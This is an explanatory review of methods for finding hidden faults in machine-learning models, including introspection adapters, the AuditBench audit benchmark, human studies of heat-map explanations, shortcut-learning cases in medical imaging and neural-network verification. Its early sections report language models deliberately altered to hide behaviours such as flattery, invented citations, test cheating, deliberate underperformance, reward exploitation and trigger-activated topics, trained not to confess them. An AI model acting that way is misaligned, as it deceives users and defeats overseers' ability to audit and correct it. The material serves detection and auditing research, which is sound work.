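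$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question "What topic were you trained on?", $y_i$ is the right answer for model $i$, and $M_i \oplus A$ is that model with the adapter $A$ added. The adapter is the same for every model, so it can't simply memorise one answer. It has to make each model's own changes show up in what the model writes.

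The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what topic it learned | 1.21 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions and guess from the answers | 1.38 |
| Ask with the adapter added | 4.76 |

Without the secret code, the adapter did about as well as asking 20 questions that included it. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although it had not been trained on triggers of that kind.

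However, the adapter's abilities were very narrow. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 right for any of the five models tested. An adapter trained on topics was also nearly useless for models that had learned a news story, scoring 1.25, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on models with hidden topics. Since every test model had a hidden topic, the experiment couldn't measure how often the adapter would invent one for a model without one.

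### An audit benchmark with 56 altered models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compare these tools on a wider range of faults. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained some versions on example conversations showing the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

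An automated investigator, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a target model and lists ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and the most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool uses a helper model to write many opening passages, which the target continues as plain text outside the usual chat format. The target's training not to confess may have less effect there.

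Tools that read or change a model's internals did worse than this. They helped somewhat on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they reduced the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on average. One tool that pushes a model's activations towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

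A useful clue didn't always lead to a correct answer. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was close to the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the fault.

The benchmark contains no sound models, and a tool gets full credit if its tenth guess is right after nine wrong ones. Its success rates therefore can't show whether a tool distinguishes faulty models from sound ones. The cause of some failures may also lie mainly with the models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 of the benchmark's models with an unaltered Qwen3-14B and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. The paper's detection method worked on all seven. The problem may be smaller in the Llama versions,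 which all showed their documented behaviour more strongly than the unaltered Llama did.

### More varied training, and false alarms

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled up Goel and colleagues' method to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and hundreds of altered versions of it. These versions had many kinds of behaviour, including harmful role-play and errors that appear only in certain tasks. A second round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. The researchers then tested the adapter by having it describe models that other projects had altered in different ways.

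With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes a model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

The adapter was also useful against an attack that is hard to spot in training data, in which a model is taught to answer harmful requests in code using examples that are either harmless or encrypted. On nine such models, the adapter's reports led to a correct description of the behaviour 57.8% of the time, although they never mentioned the encryption. On a copy of the model that exploited its scoring system, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours, compared with two without it, but its reports never stated the aim that connected them.

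False alarms are a more serious problem. Two models from the UK's AI Security Institute had learned to do badly on tests on purpose, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses reported some kind of deliberate underperformance. But so did 15.8% of the responses from models that had other faults but didn't underperform on purpose. A single report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming deliberately. Many reports from one model would be stronger evidence if the reviewer knew how much the rate varies among models without the fault.

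Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the false-alarm rate is high. When they added the adapter to the unaltered Llama model, it reported many behaviours that the model didn't have and that came from the adapter's training examples. The adapter was trained to describe a fault in each of hundreds of faulty models, so it had little training in answering that nothing is wrong. Adding sound models to the training, with "nothing is wrong" as the correct answer, seems an obvious next step.

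Nobody has yet shown that success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers can check a report of a hidden objective only when they planted the objective themselves, so they can't check one for a model in actual use. Some natural behaviours can be tested by editing a prompt, but the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried on these in 2026 didn't help, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

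## Studies of people looking for faults

An automated detector can learn to spot faulty networks from heat-map patterns that no person would notice, but in most screening proposals a person reads the explanation and decides what to do. Even a faithful explanation fails if the reviewer overlooks the hospital tag, sees it but thinks it is harmless, or approves the model despite doubts. Researchers study these failures by showing people explanations of a model with a known fault and asking whether they would trust the model.

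### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known encouraging result comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), whose paper *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

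The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered the questions again.

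| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions made the fault easier to find. Both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on snow, and 12 students suspected this before seeing any explanations. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change. The study also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it can't show whether LIME's explanations would have made students distrust a good model too.

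*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter test with a similar set of wolf and husky images. Participants study explained examples and then predict the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal. Some participants received uninformative explanations, to check whether having any explanation at all makes people pay more attention. These participants predicted the classifier's answers less well than those who had no explanations.

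### Choosing the better of two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people with no expertise in machine learning. Two classifiers sorted posts from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The first relied partly on message headers and authors' names, which would not help with other texts. The researchers trained the second after removing many of these clues from the data. The first classifier scored higher than the second on test posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on pages from religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%), so a developer who compared only their accuracy on the test posts would have chosen the worse classifier.

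Crowd workers saw explanations for both classifiers side by side, with up to six words highlighted in each of six posts, and usually picked the better classifier. They did best when a program chose posts that together covered many of the important words, rather than random posts.

In another test, workers marked words that the flawed classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took each worker an average of 3.6 minutes, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the websites, which the workers had never seen. This is better evidence than a trust rating because it shows that people's judgements improved the model.

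### Heat maps that people misread

Visual explanations gave worse results. In the TCAV study, 50 crowd workers judged from heat maps whether the networks trained on captioned photographs relied more on the picture or the caption. Each worker saw maps from one of two networks, four images at a time, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10.

Workers who saw the maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but workers who saw maps from the network trained with reliable captions thought the caption mattered more.

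The poor results may be due more to the maps than to the workers. In their watermark experiments, Clark and colleagues found that attributions tend to be high wherever something stands out, as a printed word does in a photograph. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the test doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

### Testers who relied on the model's answers

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of participants had some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

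One of the models had learned to recognize backgrounds instead of dog breeds. In its training data, each of ten breeds always appeared against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas.

| Attribution method | Normal model, median | Background fault, median | Normal model, mean | Background fault, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
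| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With two of the methods, testers clearly preferred the normal model, though some still recommended the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher on average. Yet in the same paper's experiment with birds and dogs, Integrated Gradients produced the maps that were closest, among 15 methods, to an ideal map of the background. A method can therefore score well against an ideal map and still be of little use to the people reading its maps.

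The testers also saw a model trained on random labels, a model with its top layer reset, and a normal model applied to unfamiliar breeds. They rejected all three firmly, mostly because the names of the breeds were wrong. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that people relied mainly on the model's answers, not on the attributions. The researchers tested the model with the background fault, however, on dogs in their usual scenes, where its answers gave little sign of trouble. Most testers said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, so the maps had some influence, but not enough for a firm rejection.

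Every group saw maps, so the study can't show how much the maps added. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that participants' reliance on the model's answers may be specific to dogs. Anyone who knows the breeds can see that a label is wrong, but few people could do the same with an X-ray.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a comparison without explanations and tested the effect of prior knowledge. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but did not tell the other group. Participants used the same five-point scale to rate whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The table gives the median ratings.

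| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the warning, no method led participants to firmly reject the faulty model. With the warning, only TCAV brought the median below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence against using the methods to find unknown faults.

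The ratings are somewhat more favourable than that conclusion suggests. Among participants who had no warning, the faulty model's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three methods, and these differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the faulty model scored one point below the normal one. If a company released only models rated 4 or higher, the typical reviewer using either method would have rejected the faulty model and approved the normal one. The influential training examples were less useful, because participants who saw them gave both models the same rating.

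After the warning, participants who used TCAV became more critical of both models, and the difference between the median ratings stayed at one point. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a small improvement, but rejecting faulty models more firmly isn't much help if people also become warier of sound ones. The warning didn't help by itself either, as participants who knew about spurious signals but had no explanations rated the faulty model higher than the normal one.

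### A fixed procedure for finding bugs

It helps to know how to look for faults as well as what to look for. A team at Oregon State University, funded by DARPA, built a display that explains the decisions of an AI player in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. For each decision, the display shows the moves the AI considered, what it expected to happen after each, and its estimated chance of winning. *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) reports that people's success varied widely when they explored the display however they liked.

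The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised for discussing what happened in a training exercise and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 65 people who played strategy games but had never taken an AI course looked for problems in the AI's reasoning. Everyone had the same display, but those in the structured group also had to write down why they thought the AI had made each decision and what they would change. They worked through the display one row at a time and could label each problem they found.

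The display contained ten known bugs. In one kind, the AI predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the rules of the game don't allow. The bugs arose naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in early trials rarely noticed them.

| | Free exploration | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 33 |
| Average number of problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
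| Share of the ten bugs found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Precision (how many reports were real bugs) | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The structured group did better on every bug, and its members found about three times as large a share of the bugs. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is a ratio of odds. They made about twice as many reports, and the reports were more accurate, so they weren't just flagging everything.

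Some of the gain may come from the structured group spending significantly longer on the task. That group still missed more than three quarters of the bugs, in sessions limited to two hours. The researchers had also told all participants that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems. Reviewers who don't know whether anything is wrong have a harder task, and the study doesn't show whether the procedure would lead people to report more problems in a system without faults.

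In an earlier paper from the same group, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues warn that without a rigorous process, people may reach different verdicts on the same system just because they assessed it differently. For a company that relies on a few reviewers, the result would then depend partly on who did the review.

### Detail that makes a biased model look fair

Additional information can also make people worse at noticing a fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

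Each of the 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidates' profiles and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw the statistics and charts of each candidate's scores and the real exam results of similar candidates. All the additional information was correct, but none of it showed what the model relied on.

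Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also reported more trust in it than those with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in the study worked out the full rule.

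Correll and colleagues deliberately left out measures of feature importance, which would have exposed the model, so their study is about padding and doesn't show that a correct attribution would mislead people. But a developer could easily surround a correct attribution with the same kind of padding.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies in which 818 people who were not experts in machine learning judged loan-approval models using LIME, SHAP and other displays. The better a display helped people understand a biased model, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted it.

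With the model unchanged, some changes to the display, such as stating each feature's effect explicitly, helped people detect bias more accurately, though the improvement was small (0.22 standard deviations). Other changes made the model seem less biased and raised trust in it by a similar amount, with little effect on how well people understood it. A company could therefore make a biased model more acceptable by changing the display, so an auditor should probably choose the display instead.

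### Convincing explanations from language models

Explanations written by language models raise a similar problem, because fluent reasons can support a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 paper on language-model errors, cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites attempts to make people rely on models less, which reduced excessive trust but did not make people better at deciding when to trust the model. The Oregon State procedure compares well with these attempts because it improved both accuracy and the number of reports.

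*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how well people could tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Some participants saw the model's step-by-step reasoning or a summary of it. When they found the explanation helpful, they tended to believe the answer was correct. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at catching wrong answers.

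Unhelpful explanations were useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. People found the full reasoning unhelpful for 36% of questions and the summaries unhelpful for 43.6%. They trusted the answers less in these cases, and most of those answers were wrong.

Explanations that gave reasons both for and against the answer worked best. People found them helpful 72.4% of the time, and in those cases they were the most accurate and least likely to accept a wrong answer. Counterarguments give people something to weigh instead of mostly reasons to agree. However, the experiment concerns single answers, and a model can have a serious fault even if most of its answers are right.

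### Why the results differ

Training in machine learning explains little of the difference between these studies. Crowd workers without it chose the better text classifier, while many of the testers who failed to reject the dog classifier that relied on backgrounds had experience with machine learning. It seems to matter more that people know what the model should rely on and that the explanation shows the fault in terms they recognise. An author's name is obviously irrelevant to whether a text is about atheism, and someone who plays the game knows that bases don't recover. A bright area behind a dog is harder to interpret, because it could be a fault in the model, a fault in the map or a harmless part of the picture.

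The results also depend on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers only had to say which of two classifiers was better, which is easier than deciding whether a single model is good enough to use. Their graduate students judged a single classifier but saw two mistakes that pointed to the snow. A hospital that receives Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier would have one model, no warning about the tag, and results that look mostly correct on images like the training images. The 2022 study's group without a warning was the closest to that situation, and its median rating for the faulty model was 3 out of 5 with every method.

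## Faults found in models built for real use

Some of the best-known arguments for explainers come from faults that developers introduced by accident. Researchers have found such faults in a standard image classifier, in COVID-19 detectors and in models that look for cancer mutations. Most of these were research models rather than products, but their developers had trained them in the ordinary way. The wolf-and-husky classifier is not an example, because its developers chose the photographs to make it rely on snow.

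### A classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, which researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that classifies a statistical summary of small image patches. The two models scored almost the same on horses, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model out of a possible 100.

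The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output back one layer at a time, and each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit receives 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 0.4 and 0.2. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had extended LRP to Fisher vector models, partly to look for flaws in data.

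The heat map for the neural network was brightest on the horse and rider, while the one for the Fisher vector model was brightest on a tag in the bottom left corner naming the picture's source. The researchers later found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed them in almost a decade. The test photographs had the tags too, so a model could rely on them and still score well on the test.

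Editing the pictures confirmed the fault. Without the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. The model's average heat map for the horse category was also brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, so the problem wasn't limited to a few pictures. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the model relied heavily on the hurdles.

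Testing the model on horse pictures from another source might have revealed that it relied on the tag, but nobody had a reason to try until the explanation raised that suspicion. Tests with edited pictures then proved that the model was using the tag.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a heat map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups the similar ones. A person then looks at the groups instead of every map.

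To see how it finds the number of groups, take four heat maps, two of them bright on the horse and two bright in the corner. Give maps of the same kind a similarity of 1 and maps of different kinds a similarity of 0.05. A simple version of the method puts these numbers into a matrix, with each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the separate similarities, made negative, everywhere else:

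$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&-1&-0.05&-0.05\\-1&1.1&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&1.1&-1\\-0.05&-0.05&-1&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The number of small values before the big jump is the number of groups, here two.

SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector model's horse pictures: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was mostly a check that the method worked.

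SpRAy also found a previously unknown fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so its developers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heat maps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this. It is a rare documented case of experts overlooking an accidental fault present in the explanations.

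### Removing the faults from larger datasets

The grouping still left a lot of manual work, and most early uses involved only hundreds of pictures. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended it to ImageNet, a collection of faces and a collection of skin lesions. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his examiner's body language.)

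Anders and colleagues also developed two ways to repair a model after finding an artefact. In the first, developers add the artefact to training pictures from every category and continue training. If the source tag appears as often on cars and boats as on horses, it no longer helps to identify horses. In the second, developers learn a concept activation vector for the artefact and suppress that direction inside the network, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They report that these repairs significantly reduced the models' reliance on artefacts. Deleting the affected pictures and retraining would be simpler, but it would remove a fifth of the horse pictures.

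If the concept activation vector partly represents horses as well as the tag, suppressing it could make the model worse at recognising horses.

Anders and colleagues add that accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones because an accidental artefact usually appears alongside real signs of the category, which weakens its influence on the model.

### COVID-19 detectors that failed at other hospitals

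Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected a fault before they had explained any predictions. According to the university's Allen School (2021), they were concerned about the training data. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, a network can get every diagnosis right by recognising the source.

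Developers often published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, therefore trained their own versions. They took 112,120 COVID-negative X-rays from the NIH and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. They assembled a second collection from one region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer spurious signals.

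DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first collection had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that collection but 0.76 on images from the second. For networks trained on the second collection, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The researchers say the first networks lost half their performance, which is about right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing. Simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

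A hospital could have rejected the models on these results alone. The explanations helped show what the networks had learned instead of the disease. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges.

The team also trained a pair of networks to alter X-rays, one making negative images look positive and the other doing the reverse. An image that passed through both had to come out nearly unchanged, which discouraged needless edits. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

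Of these cases, this one comes closest to using a trained explainer. However, the networks that altered the images learned from the two groups of images without using the classifiers, so their edits showed what a classifier could rely on. The classifiers' answers changed, which proves that they did rely on something in the edits, but the networks edited the lungs and the markers together, so this test can't separate their effects.

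Swapping only the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, but this was still far more than the change usually caused by swapping random patches of the same size, which the team did 1,000 times as a control. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. These results show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but they come from individual images and don't measure how often either decided a diagnosis.

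Like the chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays, some of these shortcuts may also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would be a useful clue if more men than women had the disease. The differences in patient position also appeared in both collections. Part of the 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts.

At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but the Allen School couldn't determine whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team recommends that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify possible shortcuts.

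Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, any classifier trained on those images could use the same property. The networks found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Developers can run this check before training a classifier, but it can miss shortcuts in properties they don't test.

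### Hip fractures and hospital records

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) exposed a fault without using an explainer. The researchers trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 572 of which showed a fracture. They also had records of each patient's age, sex, weight and symptoms, and of hospital details such as the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

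A model that was given only the hospital details, and no X-ray, predicted fractures better than the network did, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.78. Networks could also identify the scanner perfectly from the image, so the fracture model might have been detecting the circumstances of the scan instead of the fracture.

Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets from the same images. They kept all 207 fracture images and paired each one with the fracture-free image whose records were most similar. If both patients are the same age, have had a fall and were imaged on the same scanner, the network can't use any of those facts to identify which one has the fracture.

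| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient details | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital details | 0.52 |

After full matching, the network did no better than guessing. Matching only by age and sex would have left the problem almost entirely undetected.

A different hip-fracture network, trained by Gale and colleagues in Australia, passed the same test. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched images, though there were fewer details to match. The system first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased many fractures and left their network with little to learn from besides the details used for matching.

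The matching removed the influence of many details together, so the study can't show which one mattered most, although Adebayo and colleagues cite it as an example of a network that relied on the type of scanner. Knowing which detail mattered most would make little difference to the decision about whether to use the model.

A model like this can mislead doctors even at the hospital where it was trained. A doctor who knows a patient has fallen might combine that fact with the network's score, unaware that the score already reflects it. In a simulation, combining the network's score with patient details as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

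Matching worked because the hospital had recorded the details that mattered. PASCAL VOC's developers had no record of which photographs carried a tag, so nobody could have matched the horse pictures without first noticing the tag. A heat map can point to a small visible object that nobody has recorded, but it would probably have been little help with the scanner, which affects the whole image.

### Cancer mutations read from microscope slides

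Several groups have trained networks to predict a tumour's mutations from ordinary microscope slides, which would be cheaper than genetic tests. In March 2026, the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reported that many of these networks rely on shortcuts. The study covered 8,221 patients with four kinds of cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

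Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with another tumour feature called microsatellite instability (MSI), so a network can learn to detect MSI and predict the mutation from that. The Warwick researchers tested networks within groups of similar patients, such as only those whose tumours had MSI. MSI can't help to tell these patients apart, and accuracy fell substantially. The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. For some tasks, the grade alone scored about 75%, while the networks scored just over 80%. As at Mount Sinai, the evidence came from subgroups and records.

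Pathologists can't see mutations in the KRAS gene on a slide of lung cancer, so they don't know where a network should look and would find its heat maps hard to judge. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how a group at Brown University measured the right answer for each part of a slide instead. They used a laser to cut out clusters of cancer cells, tested each cluster for the mutation, and trained a network on the results. The network did no better than chance at classifying the clusters on a new slide. With ordinary slides, it usually classified the whole slide correctly, but it relied on signs of inflammation, which is only weakly linked to the mutation.

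*Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.70 for such a predictor, tested on pancreatic cancer at a hospital that had supplied no training data. A shortcut found only at the hospitals that supplied the training data couldn't explain that result, but inflammation could, since it occurs in patients everywhere.

### Why the successes give no detection rate

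A trained explainer such as FastSHAP found none of these faults. Conventional heat maps revealed the horse tag and helped to identify the side markers, and comparisons between groups of patients exposed the faults in the hip-fracture and BRAF models. An automated search that edited prompts found the language-model fault involving the streamer xqc, and in that case an explainer's descriptions were misleading.

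Even for ordinary heat maps, we can't tell from the published cases how often the method works, because researchers mostly write about the faults they find. Suppose they have used explainers to find 20 models with accidental faults. That would be 80% of the faulty models if there were 25 in total, and 1% if there were 2,000, but the published record would look the same. The record also leaves out most false alarms, because researchers rarely write a paper about a bright spot that turns out to be harmless.

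The cases are also easier than real screening. DeGrave and colleagues chose models they already distrusted, and they knew the models failed elsewhere before they interpreted the heat maps. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments suggest that a side marker might also look bright in a sound network's map, so the maps would have been weak evidence without the swap. Adebayo and colleagues point out that successes like finding the horse tag conflict with studies in which people struggle to find spurious signals.

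To measure a rate, researchers would have to choose a large set of working models before anyone knew which were faulty, and record everything the explainer flagged. They would then need to run outside tests, matched tests and edited inputs on every model, including those where the explainer found nothing.

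## Proving reliability, and how it compares with explaining

If we don't know how often explainers detect flaws, an explainer finding none is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Certification establishes something narrower, either by using a program to prove that the model has a stated property or by using a large random sample to bound its failure rate.

### Bounding the effect of a small change

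Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. Verifiers, the programs that prove properties of networks, mostly try to rule out changes like this. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the correct category, $c$, for every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$:

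$$\arg\max_i f_i(x') = c \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $f_i(x')$ is the network's score for category $i$. Under the most common measure of distance, every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. Nobody could test all of these altered images one by one, so a verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the output

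$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) - 1$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A positive $y$ means "pneumonia". At $a=1$ and $b=0$, the output is $1+1-1=1$.

Suppose each input may move by up to 0.2. Then $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so $y$ is at least $0.6+0.6-1=0.2$. The diagnosis therefore stays the same for every input in the range, and proving this took only a few additions.

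If each input may move by 0.3, both sums can fall to 0.4 and the bound becomes $0.4+0.4-1=-0.2$. The proof fails, even though no input in the range gives a negative output. The bound is too low because $a+b$ is lowest when $b=-0.3$ and $a-b$ is lowest when $b=0.3$, and $b$ can't be both at once. Both sums stay positive in this range, so $b$ cancels out and $y=2a-1$, which is never below 0.4.

This method proves the network robust only to changes below 0.25, although the network is robust to any change below 0.5, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault.

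### Verifiers that always reach an answer

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if it always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Interval bounds like the ones above are sound but incomplete.

A verifier can tighten these bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. In the example, $b$ then cancels out, which gives the exact minimum of 0.4. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative is harder to handle because its graph bends at zero, and the verifier has to enclose the bend between straight lines. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 over that range and gives 0.75 at an input of zero, where the real output is 0. In a deep network, these small overestimates can add up until the bound is useless.

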